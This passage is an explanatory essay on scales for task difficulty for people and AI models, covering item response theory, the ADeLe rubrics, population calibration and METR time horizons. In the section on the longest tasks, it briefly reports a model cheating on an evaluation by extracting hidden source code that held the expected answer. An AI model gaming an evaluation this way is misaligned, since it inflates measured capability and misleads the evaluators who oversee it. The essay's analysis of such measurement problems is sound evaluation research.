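The readouts were less accurate for difficulty scores based on models' results than for human ratings. This may be because human ratings of competition problems follow features visible in the text, such as the topic, while models' results depend on accidents of training that do not show in the text. The scores also did not come from the model whose activity the researchers were reading, so they may not reflect which problems are hard for that model.

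To find out whether a model struggles with the same tasks as people, researchers have to compare the model's failures with people's failures. A model could correctly judge that people find counting zeros easier than addition and still miscount the zeros itself.

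## Difficulty scales built from scores and rubrics

To compare people's failures with models' failures, researchers start with a table of right and wrong answers that has a row for each solver and a column for each item. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that use such a table to estimate each solver's ability and each item's difficulty together. Psychologists developed it for human tests, and AI researchers now use it to combine benchmarks. A newer method uses written rubrics to rate the text of the questions. Both methods put solvers and tasks on the same scale, and both must assume that solvers have something in common.

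### The Rasch model

The simplest model in the family bears the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each solver an ability θ and each item a difficulty b. The probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A solver whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. If the ability is 1.5 and the difficulty is 0.5, the probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any prediction, so the scale has no natural zero.

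Rasch valued the model for a property he called specific objectivity. If the model holds, the gap in difficulty between two items does not depend on which people take the test. Suppose one item has difficulty 0 and another has difficulty 1. To compare them, we need only look at solvers who get exactly one right, because those who get both right or both wrong provide no evidence about which item is harder.

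| Solver's ability | Chance of getting only the easier item right | Chance of getting only the harder item right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 13.4% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 23.7% | 8.7% | 2.7 |

The ratio is the same for both solvers because ability cancels out. The odds of a correct answer are e^(θ − b). Dividing the odds for the first item by the odds for the second leaves e^(b₂ − b₁), which is e¹ here. A researcher who tests schoolchildren and one who tests professors should therefore find the same difference in difficulty between the two items.

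If specific objectivity held for all solvers, they would agree on which items are harder, as the intrinsic view requires, and on how far apart the items are in difficulty. But specific objectivity follows from the formula's assumption that each item has one difficulty for everyone. We need data to find out whether that assumption is true of a particular group of solvers.

### When two groups disagree about an item

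An item shows differential item functioning if solvers from two groups have the same ability but different chances of getting it right. In the invented results below, 100 people and 100 language models each attempt two items, counting the zeros in a grid and adding three numbers. The results exaggerate the pattern in *Artificial Effort*.

| | Both right | Only counting right | Only addition right | Neither right |
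|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Models | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Everyone | 80 | 50 | 50 | 20 |

The people and the models both average 1.3 correct answers, so the two groups seem equally able. Among the people, four times as many got only counting right as got only addition right, so in the Rasch model addition is harder by ln 4, or about 1.4 units. Among the models, counting is harder by the same amount. Of all 200 solvers, 50 got only counting right and 50 got only addition right, so a single fit to everyone gives the two items equal difficulty, which is not true of either group.

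The pooled result also depends on how many solvers come from each group. With 300 models and 100 people, 70 solvers would get only counting right and 130 would get only addition right. Counting would then appear harder by about 0.6 units, although no solver had changed.

Test designers look for this problem by comparing how members of different groups with the same total score do on each item. They can then remove an affected item or give it a separate difficulty for each group. If they remove every such item, people and models will agree on the order of difficulty of the rest, but this agreement results from the selection and isn't evidence that people and models find the same tasks hard in general. The data also show only that counting is harder relative to addition for the models than for people, not which of the two items is the odd one.

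### One difficulty for each benchmark

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a model of the same family to compare AI systems across many benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the index, and Ho and colleagues described the method in December 2025 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The fit estimates one capability C for each AI model and two numbers for each benchmark, a difficulty D and a slope a:

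Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−a(C − D))

Few models have scores on every benchmark, but some have scores on both an older and a newer one. Those scores place the two benchmarks on a common scale, so the index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Researchers use a similar curve to estimate time horizons, with human completion time in place of fitted difficulty.

The slope measures how quickly scores rise with capability. Suppose benchmark X has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, while benchmark Y has a difficulty of 0.5 and a slope of 3. A model with a capability of 0 should score 50% on X and 18% on Y. A model with a capability of 2 should score 88% on X and 99% on Y. So which benchmark is harder can depend on the model's capability.

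However, the scale gives two models with the same capability the same expected score on every benchmark, even if one is better at mathematics and the other at law. This may be roughly right for current language models, because developers train them in similar ways and try to improve them on many benchmarks at once. A person with the same average score might have a very different pattern of results. The fitted difficulties therefore describe how hard the benchmarks are for a population of AI models.

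Rating a benchmark's difficulty with a single number also treats the benchmark as if it tested one thing. Its questions may require several abilities in different amounts, and two benchmarks can have the same difficulty for different reasons.

### Rating the questions

A fitted difficulty is also unknown until some solvers have tried the item. The ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") method instead rates what each question demands. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, applied 18 rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and used the ratings to describe the abilities of 15 language models. *Nature* published the work under the same title (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026).

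Zhou and colleagues avoided fitted scales because AI models change so quickly. They explain in the supplement to the *Nature* paper that all the estimates in item response theory may change when the group of solvers changes. This doesn't contradict specific objectivity, which holds only for solvers that fit the same Rasch model. Zhou and colleagues also cite two studies that looked for the abilities underlying language models' scores. Burnell and colleagues found three abilities, while Ilić and Gignac found only one a few months later, probably because the two teams had tested different models.

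Eleven of the rubrics cover general capabilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need. A separate number is the chance that a guess fails, for example 75% for a question with four options.

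The volume rating separates questions that are long from questions that require more skill. A solver that gets each simple addition right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time. An exercise that requires all ten answers is therefore harder than a single sum, but it requires no more skill with numbers, so it gets a higher rating for volume and the same rating for quantitative reasoning.

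Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more and gives three example questions for each level. The language model GPT-4o reads the rubric and the question, reasons step by step and assigns a level. Across all questions and rubrics, it made 289,944 ratings.

The levels are meant to have the same meaning in every rubric. At level l, at least 95% of random groups of 10^l people should contain someone who answers correctly. At level 3, for example, the groups have 1,000 people, which corresponds to a success rate of about 0.3% per person. The rubric designers did not test such groups. They noticed that levels of schooling, from elementary to graduate, roughly followed a pattern like this, and used it as a rule of thumb for the other rubrics.

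The rule does not always match Zhou and colleagues' examples. In one well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The solver has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest this might be level 4 for understanding other minds. By the rule, only about three people in 10,000 would answer correctly, but most adults find the puzzle easy.

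### Reading an ability from a curve

To measure a model's ability in one area, Zhou and colleagues select the questions for which no other demand has a higher level. For example, a question with level 4 for natural science and level 2 for logic counts towards natural science, but it would not if its logic level were 5. They calculate the percentage of correct answers at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it is expected to get half the questions right.

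For Llama 3.1 405B, 3,785 questions met the condition for natural science. The model got 62% of them right, and its ability was 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions would lower its average score to below 40%, but would not change its percentage at each level or its ability. Results from other models do not affect its ability either.

The ability does depend on the selection of questions in other ways. Some demands often rise together, so questions that are difficult in natural science may also be difficult in logic. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this can distort the curves. They also assume that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20, and they give this assumed point as much weight as all the real data. Since the ratings stop at 5, abilities above 5 depend heavily on that assumption.

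In ADeLe, unlike in the Rasch model, which of two questions is harder can depend on the solver. Suppose question A has level 4 for logic and level 1 for knowledge, and question B has level 1 for logic and level 4 for knowledge. A solver that is strong in logic and weak in knowledge will find A easier, while a solver with the opposite strengths will find B easier. ADeLe therefore has no single difficulty ordering, but it still defines a question's demands independently of the solver.

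The ratings can also show things about a benchmark that its overall score does not show. Zhou and colleagues found that a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most other abilities. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time covered too narrow a range of levels to distinguish strong models from very strong ones.

### Predicting results on new tasks

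To test the ratings, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate prediction program for each of the 15 models. Each program takes a question's 18 ratings and the number for guessing and estimates how likely its model is to answer correctly. They compared these programs with a language model trained to predict success from the question's text, and with a simpler program that represents the text by averaging numerical codes for its words.

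The table shows how often each method gave a higher probability to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The averages give more weight to models with higher scores.

| Questions to predict | ADeLe ratings | Trained language model | Word codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
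| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

These figures come from the 2025 preprint. The ratings had no advantage over the trained language model on familiar tasks but held up better on new ones. This suggests they capture something more general than the features of a particular benchmark. The results were worse for models that write long chains of thought. For OpenAI's o1, the figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks.

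Each program learned how one particular model responds to the demands, so accurate predictions do not show that the models agree on what is hard. Some of the accuracy also has little to do with cognitive ability. According to the supplement, atypicality, volume and the chance of guessing correctly alone gave fairly good predictions.

### A human theory of difficulty

The rubrics could describe the questions themselves or their authors' beliefs about what makes questions hard. Zhou and colleagues based the list of abilities on research into human psychology, animal cognition and AI, and chose abilities that people could understand. One co-author calls them "general (universal)" in the post *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*. Zhou and colleagues are more cautious in the supplement, where they write that "all taxonomies are culture-laden".

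People can apply the rubrics fairly consistently. Five raters scored 900 question-and-rubric pairs, with three raters for each pair. Their agreement averaged 0.83 before they discussed their differences, on an index where 0.7 generally counts as good. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86. But the raters were all the paper's co-authors and had helped develop the method, and people who share a theory can agree even if it is wrong.

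Zhou and colleagues accept that the levels have no ground truth and that human ratings are not a gold standard, but argue that a good rubric should be understandable and lead to accurate predictions. The predictions are better evidence than the agreement, because GPT-4o assigned the levels without using the 15 models' results. If the rubrics described only human beliefs about difficulty, they should not have predicted the models' failures on new benchmarks.

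If GPT-4o's ratings reflect what is hard for GPT-4o in particular, the effect is probably small. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models, and its results were the most predictable, at 0.88 on familiar tasks, but Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.87 with no part in the rating.

A more serious limit is that all 15 models learned from human-written text, so a human theory of difficulty may work well for them and still fail for a very different solver. The rubrics can also miss differences that affect how a particular model performs. Zhou and colleagues note that two phrasings of a question would usually get the same ratings even if a model answered only one correctly.

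### Calibrating levels against the world's population

ADeLe's rule of thumb mentions groups of people but does not say who belongs to them. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose using everyone in the world. If p is the proportion of the world's population that would answer a question correctly, its level is:

L = −log_B(p)

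With a base B of 10, a question that 10% of people would get right is at level 1, and one that 1% would get right is at level 2.

Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues used language models to estimate the results. They started with five collections of human test data, including PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. One PISA question asks for a man's walking speed, given the length of his steps, and 19% of the students answered it correctly. The language model received the question, this percentage and a description of the students. It then estimated what percentage of the world's population would answer correctly, taking into account factors like age, access to schooling and how much adults forget.

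Romero and colleagues compared these estimates with ADeLe's ratings. If the original rule were right, each extra level would divide the success rate by ten, but the estimated factor varied widely between kinds of demand.

| Demand | Factor by which each level divides the success rate |
|---|---|
| Volume | 32 |
| Attention | 17 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 |
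| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 |

By these estimates, moving from level 2 to level 4 makes a correct answer about 1,000 times rarer for volume but only about 2.6 times rarer for comprehension. Level 4 in one rubric is therefore not comparable with level 4 in another unless researchers adjust the scales. The exact factors are uncertain. For understanding other minds, the estimated success rate rose with the level, probably because there were too few questions at the higher levels.

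The estimates are also hard to check. Romero and colleagues gave language models the results for one subgroup of test-takers, such as younger people or those from one country, and asked them to estimate the results for everyone who took the test. On a set of verbal and series puzzles called ICAR, the models' estimates were off by three or four percentage points on average, while the subgroup's unadjusted results were off by about seven.

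The method did worse on TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. Its estimates correlated with the true results at 0.53 to 0.71, while the unadjusted results of individual countries averaged 0.83, so the language models' adjustments seem to have made the ranking of questions less accurate. The correlation was about 0.59 for a group of countries that included the United States and England, but about 0.02 for a group that included Singapore, Finland and Egypt. Romero and colleagues attribute this gap to the language models' greater familiarity with Western and English-speaking countries. The comparison also could not test the method's final step, which goes from people who took a test to people who have never taken one.

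The proposal still improves on vague claims about "human level" because it specifies which people are meant. Romero and colleagues point out that a population that includes babies and people with dementia is easier for an AI system to beat than a sample of educated adults. They also sometimes move between difficulty for people and difficulty for models. For example, they explain the steep scale for volume by saying that longer inputs are a barrier for transformers, although the calculation uses estimated success rates for people.

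They compare the world's population to a unit of length based on the average human foot, which could measure feet and any other object. But switching to another population can change the order of the questions, while switching to a larger foot would divide every length by the same number and leave the objects in the same order. On TIMSS, the ranking of questions by difficulty within a country had an average correlation of 0.79 with the ranking for all countries combined, so pupils in different countries did not find exactly the same questions hard.

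## Human completion time as a difficulty scale

Romero and colleagues rate a question's difficulty by how many people would answer it correctly. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to finish it. METR then estimates each model's time horizon, the human completion time at which it expects the model to succeed on half of tasks. A time horizon therefore places people and models on one scale, measured in minutes and hours.

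### From human times to a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents.

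*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that about four people typically attempt each METR task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. For 29% of the 228 current tasks, METR could not get a valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

Failed attempts do not affect a task's length. If everyone finishes one task in an hour, and only half the people finish another, also in an hour, both count as one-hour tasks. In von Kriegstein's terms, the scale measures how hard a task is for people, not how difficult it is.

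An agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time. If t is the human time and h is the agent's horizon, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The number b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours and b is 1.

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
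| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

This agent's 80% horizon is 30 minutes. With a steeper curve, where b is 2, its 80% horizon would be one hour and its 50% horizon would still be two hours. These horizons are human completion times, not the time the agent spends working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

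### What the curve assumes

Because the curve always falls, using it means assuming that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models on average. This is a weak version of the claim that people and models share a difficulty ordering, and individual tasks can be exceptions. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Human completion time is a poor predictor of which group a task in this range falls into.

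METR also bases the scale on a particular kind of solver, a professional who starts a task with little background, as a new employee would. Somebody who already knew the project might finish much sooner. METR excludes length that comes only from repetition. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them in parallel.

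One alternative is to count steps. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires, and call this a property of the task. But that number depends on how much a solver can do in one action. According to METR, agents often write a program in one attempt where a person would build it up gradually, and they need to look up less. A step count therefore needs a reference solver too, or at least a fixed list of permitted actions.

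### Equal multiples of human time

Under METR's formula, each doubling of human time also divides an agent's odds of success by the same number, whether the task grows from two minutes to four or from two hours to four. Nguyen and Fithian tested this using the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced the straight-line relationship between the logarithm of human time and difficulty for AI with a flexible curve that all the models share. In one version, they also used item response theory to estimate how hard each task was for the models.

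The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. On average, the models did barely worse on 30-minute tasks than on 2-minute tasks, although the 30-minute tasks take people 15 times as long.

The invented numbers below use the Rasch formula to show what this does to time horizons.

| Human time | Difficulty for models | Success at ability 2.0 | Success at ability 2.3 | Success at ability 5.0 |
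|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 2.0 | 50% | 57% | 95% |
| 30 minutes | 2.3 | 43% | 50% | 94% |
| 5 hours | 5.0 | 5% | 6% | 50% |

An improvement of 0.3 in ability raises the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes, but it raises the success rate on any task by only a few percentage points. The next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to five hours, requires an ability improvement of 2.7. Both increases look the same size on METR's chart because its scale is logarithmic.

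Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on new families of tasks better than a straight-line version of METR's method on all 12 measures they used. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods nearly agree, so the flat region affects estimates of progress around the time of GPT-4 more than it affects recent estimates.

Human time is a good predictor of which METR tasks are harder for models over the whole range. It predicts difficulty poorly within the flat region, so an examiner could not use it to rank a five-minute task against a 20-minute task for these models.

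### Tasks outside programming

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested agents on 108 tasks that involve operating a desktop computer. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to collect evidence from emails and bank records to file an expense claim, and a new email may arrive that changes what it should do.

Agents did worse on tasks that take people longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed a longer one.

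But these agents failed more than three quarters of the shortest tasks, and *OSWorld 2.0* reports that tasks people find easy often remain hard for agents. By contrast, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Opus 4.7, had a horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks. Tasks that take people an hour can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for similar models, depending on the kind of work.

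Strict scoring explains part of the contrast. An *OSWorld 2.0* task has 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent must meet all of them to complete the task. The best agent earned 54.8% of the available partial credit but completed 20.6% of the tasks.

The agents' typical mistakes suggest another reason, which is that human completion time barely reflects some of what makes a task hard for agents. They forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task and skipped final checks. Reading a new email may add only a minute to a person's time, but an agent that misses it can fail the whole task.

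Nguyen and Fithian cite two more cases in which human completion time was a poor predictor of AI success. METR found a low correlation between the two on questions about videos, and Mertens and colleagues found that human time predicted little across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

### Predicting human time from models' results

If human time and difficulty for models are closely related, researchers can also estimate human time from model results. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala et al., 2026) estimated the difficulty of tasks from several benchmarks using only records of which models succeeded, then compared these estimates with human times for 170 METR tasks. A straight-line fit accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time.

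Liu and colleagues used this line to predict human times on other benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of computer security challenges, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the time taken by the first people to solve the challenge. However, they excluded every challenge that no model solved, because they could not estimate its difficulty reliably. The excluded challenges may include some that people solve quickly, and those are the most likely to break the pattern. Even without them, the predictions accounted for only 45% of the variation in human times.

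The fit on METR's tasks is good evidence that tasks much harder for people are generally harder for models too. But the tasks range from single actions on a computer to research engineering, so a straight line can fit the whole range well and still miss a flat region in the middle.

Liu and colleagues also estimated that models' horizons double about every six months. They describe this as independent support for METR's trend, but it is only partly independent because they used METR's human times to convert difficulty to hours.

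### Half-lives and changing hazards

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple reason why agents succeed less often at tasks that take humans longer. He suggested that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that each further minute of human work carries the same risk of failure if the agent has not failed already. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. With a half-life of two hours, it completes 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. If this were true of every task, human time would measure the total risk that each task poses to an agent, as well as ranking tasks by difficulty.

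Later analyses favoured a declining hazard, as Zhao (2026) recounts in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Fergus Hamilton fitted curves with a shape parameter that equals 1 for a constant hazard and is lower for a declining one. The estimates were about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. A solver that completes 80% of one-hour tasks would complete 64% of two-hour tasks if its hazard were constant and about 75% if the shape parameter were 0.37. In February 2026 Ord abandoned the constant-hazard model and concluded that an agent's hazard falls as a task goes on.

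Zhao objects that the curve cannot support this conclusion because it combines different tasks. Suppose that an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of human work on half of all tasks, and never fails on the other half. It will complete 75% of one-hour tasks, 62.5% of two-hour tasks and about 56% of three-hour tasks. The risk seems to fall from 25% in the first hour to 17% in the second and 10% in the third, even though it is constant within each task. This happens because tasks on which the agent never fails make up a growing share of the longer tasks it completes.

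Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves a stronger result under a standard statistical model. If b in METR's formula is below 1, the same curve could come from hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task, and measuring the curve more precisely would not show which.

Repeated runs of the same task can show whether tasks that take humans the same time are equally hard for a model. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its runs on two-hour tasks. If it has a 50% chance on every such task, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, both runs will succeed 50% of the time. In METR's data, all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that this would happen in about 60% of cases if the runs were independent and each model's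 chance of success depended only on human completion time. Tasks that take humans the same time therefore differ considerably in how hard they are for a given model.

Zhao used the repeated runs to estimate hazards and found no clear evidence of a decline for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the estimates suggested a rising hazard. In the newer data, the result depended on the source of the human times. None of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people.

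All these estimates assume that the first two hours of a four-hour task are like a complete two-hour task. METR's data cannot show whether this is true, because each task has only one length. Without that assumption, an apparently rising hazard may only mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than human completion time. Giving agents the same task at several lengths could separate the two explanations.

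### The longest tasks

METR's estimates are least certain for the strongest models. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein calls the measurement "extremely noisy" (quoted in Lee, 2026). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains that the task set contains few very long tasks and that their human times are more often guesses. Lee points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 also solved some of the hardest tasks, which makes it difficult to put an upper limit on its horizon.

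In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how cheating was treated. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such a run as a success would lengthen the model's horizon without showing that it could do the work. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a contest to speed up the training of a small language model.

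METR released a larger update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans much longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

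Measuring stronger models requires longer tasks, but these make the scale depend more on experts' estimates. If an expert overestimates a task's length because it looks hard, the scale partly measures beliefs about difficulty, as a rubric does. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty for models may not rise linearly with human time beyond the current range. There may be another flat region, or a steep one, among tasks that take people weeks.

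### An hour as a unit

The main advantage of human time is that people outside the field understand it. A fitted difficulty of 1.3 means nothing without the rest of the table it came from, but an employer knows roughly what two hours of a new programmer's work is worth. METR warns against reading more than that into human time, because its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge their work as a whole.

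Ramez Naam makes a stronger objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using OpenAI data on the company's internal work, Naam argues that from June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. This counts against using the chart to forecast real work, but it does not show that METR mismeasured its own tasks.

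On those tasks, the average trend is fairly robust. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, the new values generally fell within the earlier margins of error. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's horizons with their own estimates of the models' abilities from an item response model that allows for the flat region. After they rescaled the abilities to METR's units, the two sets of values were almost identical. They conclude that METR's method may in effect measure ability on its task set, and that the trend can be informative even where the conversion to human hours is wrong.
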